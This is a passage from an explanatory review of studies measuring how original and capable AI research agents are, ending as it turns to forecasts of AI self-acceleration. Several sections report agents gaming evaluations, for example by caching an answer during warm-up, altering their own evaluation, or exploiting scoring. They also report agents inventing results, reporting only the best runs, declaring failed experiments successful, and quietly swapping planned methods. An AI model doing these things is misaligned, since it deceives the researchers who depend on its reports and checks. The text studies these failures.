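The newer models' ideas also look better when read individually. GPT-5.4-mini scored each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a specific obstacle. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.76, Claude Sonnet 4.6 2.60, and the human papers 2.56. GPT-5.4-mini also flagged 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's ideas as superficial combinations, but only 0.1% of Sonnet 4.6's. About half of Sonnet 4.6's proposals share the same kind of motivation, but a reviewer could not see this from a single proposal.

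The comparison with people is less fair than the comparison between models. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers they had read, which encourages ideas that bridge those papers. The human ideas also come from thousands of different teams, and any one team might have a narrow range too. The second objection matters less if thousands of teams start getting ideas from the same few models.

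#### Agents told to be original

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) studied five methods of generating ideas. All five prompt the model for bold ideas, an obvious remedy for narrow proposals. Agent Laboratory's instructions, for example, call for ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Tang and Yang ran each method with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology, so their results cover much more than machine learning.

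Each run began with five related papers. Software turned every idea and paper into a vector, and Tang and Yang used the angles between the vectors to measure variety and distance from the sources separately:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\big), \qquad \text{distance}_i = 1-\cos(x_i,\bar{s})$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of idea $i$, $n$ is the number of ideas in a research area, and $\bar{s}$ is the average vector of the five starting papers. Breadth is low if the ideas resemble each other, and distance is low if an idea resembles the starting papers.

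The models' ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers in the same areas. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 12 fields except mathematics. The gap in distance was larger: the models' ideas averaged 0.322, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five sources averaged 0.410. Some of that gap comes from the choice of comparison, because the models had to work from all five sources, while a human paper may cite one in passing and be about something else.

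GPT-5.4, the newest model, stayed closer to its sources (0.289) than Llama-3.1-8B (0.337), a small model released in 2024, and its ideas were also less varied. A weak model may drift from its sources because it loses track of the topic, so a greater distance isn't always a sign of originality. Still, these results don't support the view that stronger models move further from their sources.

The method of generating ideas affected distance more than the choice of model did. A simple prompt gave an average distance of 0.265, and Agent Laboratory gave 0.382. But Agent Laboratory's ideas covered 25.0% of the topics that became common in the field the next year, compared with 33.1% for the simple prompt. The extra distance apparently came from ideas outside the directions researchers were taking, which could mean the ideas were original or poor.

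### Proposals compared with the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste*, released in November 2026, tests whether models propose the ideas that researchers later pursued. Agents built on six models searched papers published by the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The team compared these proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

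A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, an LLM judge looks at the five most similar proposals and decides which of these parts at least one proposal shares. Rare matches count for more. The weight of part $i$ is

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In world models, about 25% of the papers share a problem with another paper and 6% share a research plan. The weights are therefore about 2 and 4, and a proposal gets twice as much credit for anticipating a plan as for anticipating a problem.

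Researchers don't often match each other either. The 2026 papers scored between 10.5% and 13.9% when compared with one another, depending on the area. The models averaged 18% of that human level, or roughly 2%. They did somewhat better at choosing which earlier papers to cite, reaching 26% of the human level.

The models were weakest on methods. One paper by human researchers deals with large networks that use only some of their parts, called experts, for each word. Loading experts from slow memory takes time, so the researchers trained the network to reuse the ones it had loaded recently. Qwen3.8-27B identified the same problem but proposed predicting which experts the network would need and loading them early, without changing the network. In another attempt, the same model did propose training for reuse, but such matches with the human method were rare.

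The team let two of the models write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times the original number. Matching rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level.

#### Why a low match is hard to interpret

Later models did not match better. The two models trained before 2026, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached about 26% of the human level, while the four released in 2026 reached 14%. This is surprising because the newer models may have been trained on some of the 2026 papers. But all six are small, cheap or mid-sized models, and none was among the strongest of its time, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

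Matching is also a debatable standard of taste. Like HindSight, it favours conventional ideas over original ones. Some of the 2026 papers may have started from an AI model's suggestion.

The expert reviews in *IdeaTaste* show that the model that matches the most human ideas doesn't necessarily write the best proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but its proposals received the highest rating of any model's, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. One possible reason is that vague proposals are easier to match. Reviewers rated only 16 proposals per model, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

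Some evidence points the other way. Reviewers expected proposals that matched no human paper to succeed less often than those that did (46.6 compared with 54.2). The team takes this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities people had overlooked. That is plausible for the average proposal, but reviewers only predicted success, and in the 2025 study by Si and colleagues such predictions were a poor guide to which ideas would work.

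Variety was easy to change. K2 Horizon, the largest model tested, scored 48.6% for variety of ideas in machine learning systems when it chose its own subjects. When the team assigned topics and let agents read each other's proposals, the score rose to 84.6%, close to the 85.0% for human papers. Its ideas matched human ones only slightly more often after the change. Assigning topics can therefore widen a laboratory's range of proposals, but it won't necessarily make them better.

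### Originality in finished experiments

A proposal can be unlike anything in print and still fail, so finished work provides a stricter test. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original methods in 540 submissions from TasteVal, 30 from each of 18 models. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature for each submission and gave it one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
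| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines known components in a way that nobody has published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one known component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions was an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also had about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs labelled, including failed experiments, and found no inventions there either. If the 540 submissions were independent, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about one in 180.

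The models' submissions did change in a smaller way. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs with higher multipliers were composed. Modified submissions made up at most one in 30 from any model before GPT-5.6 Sol and became more common afterwards. Since newer models have higher multipliers, they have moved from adjusting recipes to combining components, and lately to altering some of those components.

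The experts invented nothing either. Probably only about two of their submissions (8%) were modified, which is too few to show that people are more original than models on these tasks. With forty GPU hours to work on a problem with a fixed score, both people and models may do better by trying methods that have worked before than by inventing new ones.

#### Rare novelty and frequent shortcuts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a few cases that they counted as novel. Seven models made three attempts at each of 36 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code or building a predictive model. Claude Opus 4.8 classified each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. Li and colleagues then checked by hand every solution it had classified as novel.

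Only three solutions (1.2%) passed. GLM-5.2 designed a reversible circuit that compares numbers without using any spare bits. Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving, shifting the image accordingly and correcting the errors. LongCat-2.0 found a few bits in a neural network's normalisation layers that acted as a chokepoint for the whole network. All three solutions used familiar components and were novel in recognising that those components suited the task. Jaffe and Sherburn would probably have labelled these solutions composed or modified, so the two studies don't conflict.

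The largest group, 111 solutions or 44%, added several known optimisations to a standard approach. Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the evaluation instead of solving the task, and half of those came from GPT-5.5. In a separate part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard calculation. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run, which raised its score without making the calculation faster. Such tricks can look inventive if only the score is visible, so a high score from an unusual method needs checking before anyone calls it a discovery.

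None of the three novel solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models that scored highest when only the best of three attempts counted. But three cases are too few to show that originality doesn't rise with general ability. If all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel solution, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of the three came from the top two. Li and colleagues may also have missed some novel solutions, because they checked only those that Opus 4.8 had flagged and only the best-scoring attempt at each task.

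#### Asking for bolder experiments

Instructions seem to make more difference when agents can test their ideas. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents try to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, in subjects such as astronomy, genomics and ecology. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, mostly with routine changes such as different learning rates and larger networks. The agents were also poor judges of their own originality. Claude, for example, repeatedly described a standard schedule for lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

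Zhong and colleagues then gave two agents extra instructions. They told the agents to read widely and act like a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on adjusting settings, and explained how to run experiments efficiently. They also added an hourly checklist, which included the question of whether an expert in the field would find the current experiment interesting. The average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

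On a benchmark about electricity grids, Opus 4.6 reduced the error by 91% with the extra instructions, compared with 64% without them. With the instructions, it scored the neural network's predictions using only the laws of physics, so the network could learn without worked answers. It also used the network's prediction as a starting point for solving the grid's equations directly.

It is unclear how much of the doubling came from better ideas, because the instructions also made the agents waste less GPU time. But the grid example suggests that a model can produce a wider range of ideas than it usually does. Someone comparing generations could therefore mistake a change in usual behaviour for a change in originality.

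### What made one small model faster to train

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. It keeps a detailed log of which ideas produced progress. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026, METR published a classification of every record, which it made with help from Claude Code.

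METR rated the depth of each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. A shallow idea might be a new setting or a software library upgrade, and a moderate one adapts something in a way that takes expertise. A deep idea is new or comes from an unexpected field, and a breakthrough is a new contribution that others adopt widely. METR also recorded whether contributors had imported an idea unchanged, adapted it or invented it.

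Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speed-up of roughly 21 times. If the gains multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs added a factor of only about 1.5. The figures for where ideas came from point the same way:

$$\underbrace{6.7}_{\text{imported}} \times \underbrace{3.0}_{\text{adapted}} \times \underbrace{1.6}_{\text{invented}} \approx 32, \qquad \frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 31} \approx 14\%$$

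The product is close to the actual 31. When the total gain is divided among the sources using logarithms, inventions account for about 14% of it.

Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a human contributor. METR considered none of them deep, but points out that a random sample of four recent human records would look much the same. One agent, Station, did notice that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody knows how much the people guided these agents or how many attempts failed.

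#### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR used the same contest to test agents working alone. It measured each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The measure assumes that an agent's progress slows down sooner than people's, as it did in RE-Bench.

METR first had to estimate what progress costs when people do the work. Two of the most active contributors said that six of their records, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined such reports with a language model's estimates for all the records and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. If $A(x)$ is the agent's percentage gain after spending $x$ dollars, the horizon $x^*$ is the point where

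$$A(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{2500}$$

An agent with a horizon of $3,300 has therefore gained about 1.3% by the time it has spent that much.

The agents started from the 78th record, at 85.56 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains and had horizons of $2,300 and $3,300, respectively.

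These amounts depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost may well be higher than $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of about 24 hours that METR counted. The improvement over GPT-5 is more certain than any of the amounts, because GPT-5's real gain was zero, which makes its horizon zero whatever the human cost.

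The newer agents' gains came mainly from small adjustments. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the code, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer said he would accept roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best agents, but he described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He was more impressed by GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the agent developed by measuring how long each training step took. He rejected other ideas as brittle, including one that stopped training the first time the loss reached the target.

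### How much progress needs deep ideas

This evidence suggests that a research team can make substantial progress without original ideas. Most of the speed-up in the contest came from applying or adapting existing methods, and Opus 5.5 beat TasteVal's expert baseline without inventing anything. METR also estimates that an invented change took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as one that imported a known method.

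But somebody had to invent the methods that others imported. One record cut training time by about 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. METR counts this as shallow because the contributor only had to adopt the library, although building it was sophisticated work. The contest shows how much a small project can gain by borrowing from a large research community. The community as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so it needs a larger share of original ideas than the 14% in the contest.

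Borrowing also becomes harder over time. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. By then, contributors had already used many of the best ideas from published research. An agent that is good at finding and combining known methods may make fast progress on a neglected problem and then slow down, but may achieve little from the start if it joins a well-studied problem late. This could explain why agents beat the published result on all 20 of Zhong and colleagues' benchmarks but gained at most about 1.5% in the speedrun.

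The size of a speed-up can also be a poor guide to an idea's value. The one early invention was Muon, a new method for updating a network's weights during training. It counts as a single record, but the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. A change of settings that saves the same number of seconds may be useless outside the contest. METR also cites research finding that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose advantage grows with scale, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Results from a contest to train a small model will tend to understate the value of such ideas.

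The two contributors' accounts suggest that a shortage of ideas limited even small gains. They spent most of their time on approaches that failed, and once an idea worked, carrying it out was usually quick. Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR's agents had 32 GPUs throughout, and in most runs experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. More computing time let the agents test more variations but did not lead them to a deep idea.

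## Whole research projects run by agents

In METR's speedrun, every change to the code produced a new training time, so the agents could always measure their progress. An agent that runs a whole research project has to decide for itself what evidence would answer the question, recognize when an approach has failed, and write up the result so that other people can use it. Several studies of such projects describe what went wrong in enough detail to show which problems newer models no longer have.

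### Four attempts with models from 2025

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn a research idea into a finished machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, experimental plans, evaluation of results, revisions and outline of the paper. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, carried out the experiments and wrote the text.

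The idea agent generated ideas by combining two published papers at a time. LLM reviewers cut these to the best three in each of three research areas. Trehan and Chopra then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers whether the ideas were good and feasible, and chose four. These four had passed more checks than most of the AI ideas in earlier studies.

Three of the four projects failed anyway. One was meant to combine two existing methods so that a model would learn how an environment behaves and plan ahead in it. Training was so slow that it had completed only 1% of its steps when it hit usage limits. The coding agent then replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one and described the change as closer to current research. The new code was easier to run but no longer tested the idea.

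Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift*, and it is one of six recurring problems. The agents also used outdated software they had seen in training, even when told to look up the current version. In long sessions they forgot earlier decisions and made up new settings. They reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, in one case when it had produced only a dummy reward signal. The last two problems were gaps in the agents' knowledge of the field and poor judgment in designing experiments.

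The fourth project tested whether a method for spotting made-up answers could also detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It couldn't, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one. The human reviewer called the paper technically sound but noted that it was original mainly in showing the limits of a borrowed method.

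People did more in this project than the conference's AI authorship label suggests. Trehan and Chopra edited the paper with Claude in two rounds, including one to tone down exaggerated claims. They also ended most of the failed experiments themselves, so the agents had few chances to recover from failure.

Other systems from this period misreported their results, which is a more serious problem. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which take a project from hypothesis to paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, both systems invented results when experiments went badly, and reported only the best of several runs of the same experiment. The team had to investigate extensively to find this, so a researcher who used such a system might not have noticed.

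### Inventing a method that the agent hasn't seen

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) replaced reviewers with a measured score. They started with 1,387 papers given special recognition at 2025 conferences, filtered them to 90, and chose five by hand. For each paper, they kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods used for comparison, but removed the new method. The agent then had up to 24 hours on one GPU to come up with its own method and beat the older ones.

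An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. It also produced valid results for only 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, which mostly involve testing the same method on different data. But the successful run also beat the published method that the researchers had removed, which came from a paper highlighted at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. With so few runs, GPT-5's true success rate on tasks like these could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

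Garikaparthi and colleagues also report the ratio of the agent's score to the published method's score, which can be misleadingly high. If an older method scores 80 and the published one 84, an agent that only reruns the older method gets a ratio of 0.95. The number of runs that beat the older methods is a better measure of whether the agent discovered anything.

GPT-5's results stopped improving after about nine hours. It rushed, managed its time badly, relied too heavily on weak hypotheses and had trouble keeping track of parallel experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each run in its developer's own scaffold, showed a similar gap between what they could occasionally do and what they did reliably.

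Newer models have done much better on a related test in Scientist World, where most of their attempts to design a new method beat the published one. Those experiments were scaled down, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-5 usually failed to beat even the older methods, so better models probably explain part of the difference.

### Shadow evaluations

Scientist World and ResearchGym both tell the agent what to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question with no score to improve. In their method, called a *shadow evaluation*, the agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

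The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question. But they know that an AI wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach. Grading takes so much expert time that the study covered only two papers.

Submitting AI papers to ordinary blind review would avoid some of that bias, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI papers and announce only the ones that get in. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

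#### What the agents managed to do

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a tabular model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in the OpenClaw scaffold, with $3,000 for model fees, additional money for GPUs and full web access.

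The original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1. Both exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The agents handled the engineering well. They wrote large literature reviews, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the scaffold, which Kirgis and colleagues fixed. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

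The agents' opening ideas were also good. Both reviewers noticed that the hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, the reviewers found the proposed directions impressive. The projects failed because of what the agents did between having an idea and writing the paper.

#### Five ways the projects went wrong

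The agents' most damaging problem was poor judgement about what counts as a convincing answer. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and when they found no effect, they took this as proof that the hypothesis was wrong. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signals existed.

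If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, a researcher who relies on it will abandon a correct hypothesis 70% of the time. The agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, so those were the first they abandoned.

Both agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

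Criticism didn't improve the drafts much. A separate copy of the model reviewed them as a conference referee would, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have gotten better data or run a different experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools.

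These harsh reviews contrast with SoundnessBench, in which LLM judges approved most weak proposals. But both of the reviewed papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The other two problems were poor awareness of resources and a failure to follow instructions. Both agents could see how much money and time they had left, and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the full budget, but each stopped with more than half of its money for model fees unspent. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for outside reviews.

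#### Whether another model would have done better

To check whether Claude or OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects using GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold, with the same time and budget for model fees. Nearly all the same problems appeared. This makes it less likely that one model or scaffold caused them, although the whole study includes only five runs, two of them pilots. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

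The result seems to conflict with TasteVal, in which Opus 4.8 came close to the expert baseline. The main difference is probably that models in TasteVal could check their progress against a score. The two that had to work with the score hidden were less efficient. The shadow evaluations had no score, so the agents had to decide what a good answer would look like, and they accepted answers that weren't good enough.

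Some of the researchers attribute this weakness to a lack of creativity, while others blame poor judgement or a tendency to stick with early conclusions. A better scaffold might reduce that tendency by making the agent start again from time to time, but it would help less if the agent couldn't tell a good direction from a bad one.

### Which problems went away

The studies so far used models released between spring 2025 and mid-2026. The table compares the problems they found:

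| Part of the work | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting code and machines to work | Frequent errors, often from outdated software | Hard to judge, because the software was set up in advance | Fixed almost everything without help |
| Staying on course | Forgot settings and replaced hard methods with easy ones | Ran into limits on how much text it could keep in view | Ignored rules on exploration and paper length |
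| Using time and money | Treated slow training as an error | Impatient, with poor planning | Left most of the money for model fees unspent |
| Judging the results | Declared success after clear failures | Too confident in weak hypotheses | Abandoned promising hypotheses after weak tests |

Routine technical problems have become much less of an obstacle. Larger budgets may explain some of the improvement, since ResearchGym limited each run to roughly $10 to $20 in model fees. But a larger budget doesn't give an agent the skill to repair a crashing machine, so much of the gain probably comes from the models.

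The agents' judgement about their results changed but did not clearly improve. The earlier agents claimed too much, while Opus 4.8 gave up attractive claims and published negative results that its experiments were too weak to support. This is more honest, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. But publishing unsupported negative results is still bad research, because a false negative can lead other researchers to abandon an approach that works.

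Newer systems sometimes cheat too. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes 70 research campaigns, covering five tasks and 14 combinations of model and scaffold. In some of the runs that used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model, the system changed how its own results were evaluated. The paper proposes that people specify the task, the evaluation and the standard for each stage before the agent begins, which is difficult when the question is as open as those in the shadow evaluations.

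### When agents choose the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, people had already identified two worthwhile research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) left the choice of question to a coding agent. People gave the agent general instructions and a one- or two-sentence description of a research area, and it produced five complete papers without further input on the research.

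AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for the main track of a conference, and gave them low scores for novelty and for how widely the findings applied. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. During development, changing the sentences that described the research area changed the kind of research the agent did, so even this brief description gave people a good deal of influence over the research questions.

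#### A community of 936 agents

A much larger experiment took place on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories used agents that read the literature, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and published the results. According to Times Higher Education, people chose the broad themes, and 936 agents published 936 studies, mostly on AI topics such as how to train language models further and how they work internally. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves.

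The organisers compared some of the studies with recent preprints by people. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, explains that two LLM judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human papers without knowing who had written them. The average scores out of ten were:

| Measure | Agents' papers | Human papers |
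|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' papers scored about two points higher than the human papers on rigour and on matching claims to evidence, and less than half a point lower on novelty and significance. Counting the papers that introduced a new method, concept or problem setting shows a far larger gap in originality. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers did, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

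The agents' papers scored above 7 for novelty, even though four out of five were counted as introducing nothing new. The judges may have used only a narrow part of the scale. They may also have rewarded papers for sounding novel, as the judge in Jiang's study seemed to do. The count is easier to interpret because it is based on whether a paper introduced something new, although a minor new setting counts as much as a major new method.

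Some of the gap probably comes from what people choose to publish. Researchers often drop projects that produce nothing new, so those projects never become preprints. The agents typically published one study each, and their community valued negative results as much as positive ones. Comparing the agents' papers with every project people started over the same period might show a smaller gap.

Limited budgets may also help explain why, without direction from people, the agents tended to study small open models and make minor changes to existing benchmarks. Such experiments are cheap, and the laboratories had set limits on spending. But the shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt that larger budgets would lead to bolder questions, since the agents in them had money left over and still chose small experiments.

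#### Rigour on paper and in the code

The high scores for rigour are limited evidence that the experiments were sound, because the judges rated the text of the papers, which can describe a careful experiment even when the code contains a mistake. The organisers found that agents often missed errors in code and overstated the meaning of negative results when the evaluation relied on the text alone.

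Running the code exposed many of these errors. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that agents' important criticisms were followed up by rerunning code and comparing the results with the data, and that the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases (49%). The rate for all 936 studies is probably lower, because these cases had already attracted serious criticism. But it is high enough to make a rigour score of nine out of ten hard to accept without checking the code.

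The agents did some of this checking themselves. One publicly withdrew its main claim before finishing its paper, and one laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers ran the code as well as reading the text. The resulting studies were easier to check than many human papers because they included their code and data.

The experiment can't show how research changes between model generations, because the laboratories chose different models and self-reported how much people had intervened. It does suggest that low originality isn't just a feature of one scaffold, since the agents came from 35 laboratories.

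### A chemistry project in a robotic laboratory

All these projects consisted of computer experiments, which an agent can rerun within minutes or hours. In October 2026, Google and the Polish company Molecule.one tested whether AI could choose and carry out a chemistry project. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, which controls a robotic laboratory.

The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that the researchers asked the system to look for valuable new reagents that would make new reactions possible, and to design a process that happens entirely in a single container. Within three days, the system had proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that a bond between carbon atoms would join two common building blocks. Many drugs contain structures of this type, so a cheap way to make them could be useful.

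Maria then took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which human chemists adjusted before the robots began. The experiments produced some promising intermediate products but did not move the nitrogen. The chemists examined the products and found that two starting materials used in almost every experiment reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had predicted.

Nearly all of the 384 experiments used the same incompatible combination, so one mistake ruined almost the whole set despite its size. The same can happen when an agent tries five versions of one idea. A small trial with more varied materials might have revealed the problem sooner. One experiment that didn't use the combination worked.

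The chemists confirmed part of that result by hand, then asked the AI to plan another round without the troublesome material. This time, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In a final test of the complete process in one container, six of seven worked. By 1 November, about a month after the start, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

Inc. Russia adds that the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The process also uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. Whether the process will work on an industrial scale is still unknown.

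The proposal was evidently worth pursuing, even though the first attempt to carry it out failed. The result depended on human chemists, who worked out what had gone wrong. They also found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited. The case shows that an AI system can propose a useful direction outside machine learning, but not that it could have recovered from the failure alone.

#### An earlier project in the same laboratory

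Molecule.one had announced similar work with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in June. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that drug chemists already use and suggested adding a mild oxidant to improve it. Over 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated some of the reactions by hand, 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials gave higher yields than before.

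The October project looks more ambitious because it aimed for a new way to build molecules, while the earlier one improved an existing reaction. This difference is not a measured gain between model generations, because the models came from different companies and in October the researchers had specifically asked for new reactions. In both projects, people approved or adjusted the experiments and checked the results.

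Both projects go further than the robotic laboratories of 2023 in choosing what to work on. According to IT之家, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind that year made 36 of the 57 materials that people had chosen as targets.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies report faster progress in their own laboratories. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

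OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This description fits the outside studies fairly well. Opus 4.8 could handle days of engineering, but it failed when asked to answer an open question.

Some of the companies' claims are hard to check. In July, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6 Sol partly by saying that it had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in its 81-page document on Sol's capabilities and safety.

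A report by OpenAI and academic partners is more informative because it describes individual projects. It covers eight attempts to improve scientific software with coding agents, mostly in biology. In one project, an agent-built program cut the time for quality checks on genetic data from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. In another, agents rewrote a program that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in the genome, and the new version gave the same result as the old one for more than 99.8% of the fragments tested.

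In these projects, the researchers could compare the new software with a program that already worked, an advantage most new research lacks. Even so, the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their results were scientifically correct, and much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to checking it.

METR found no evidence that the four laboratories it examined relied on agents to set their research agendas. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 26%, because an agent can lead work that people have chosen. A further rise in that share would show that people were delegating more research, but they might still be choosing all the questions.

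## What the measured trends imply for forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters argue that AI research will soon speed itself up. They expect AI systems to get better at choosing and running experiments, and better choices to yield more progress per hour of computing. That progress would then produce AI systems that are better at research, so the effect would grow with each cycle. A forecast of runaway progress depends on all of these claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

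### The argument, step by step

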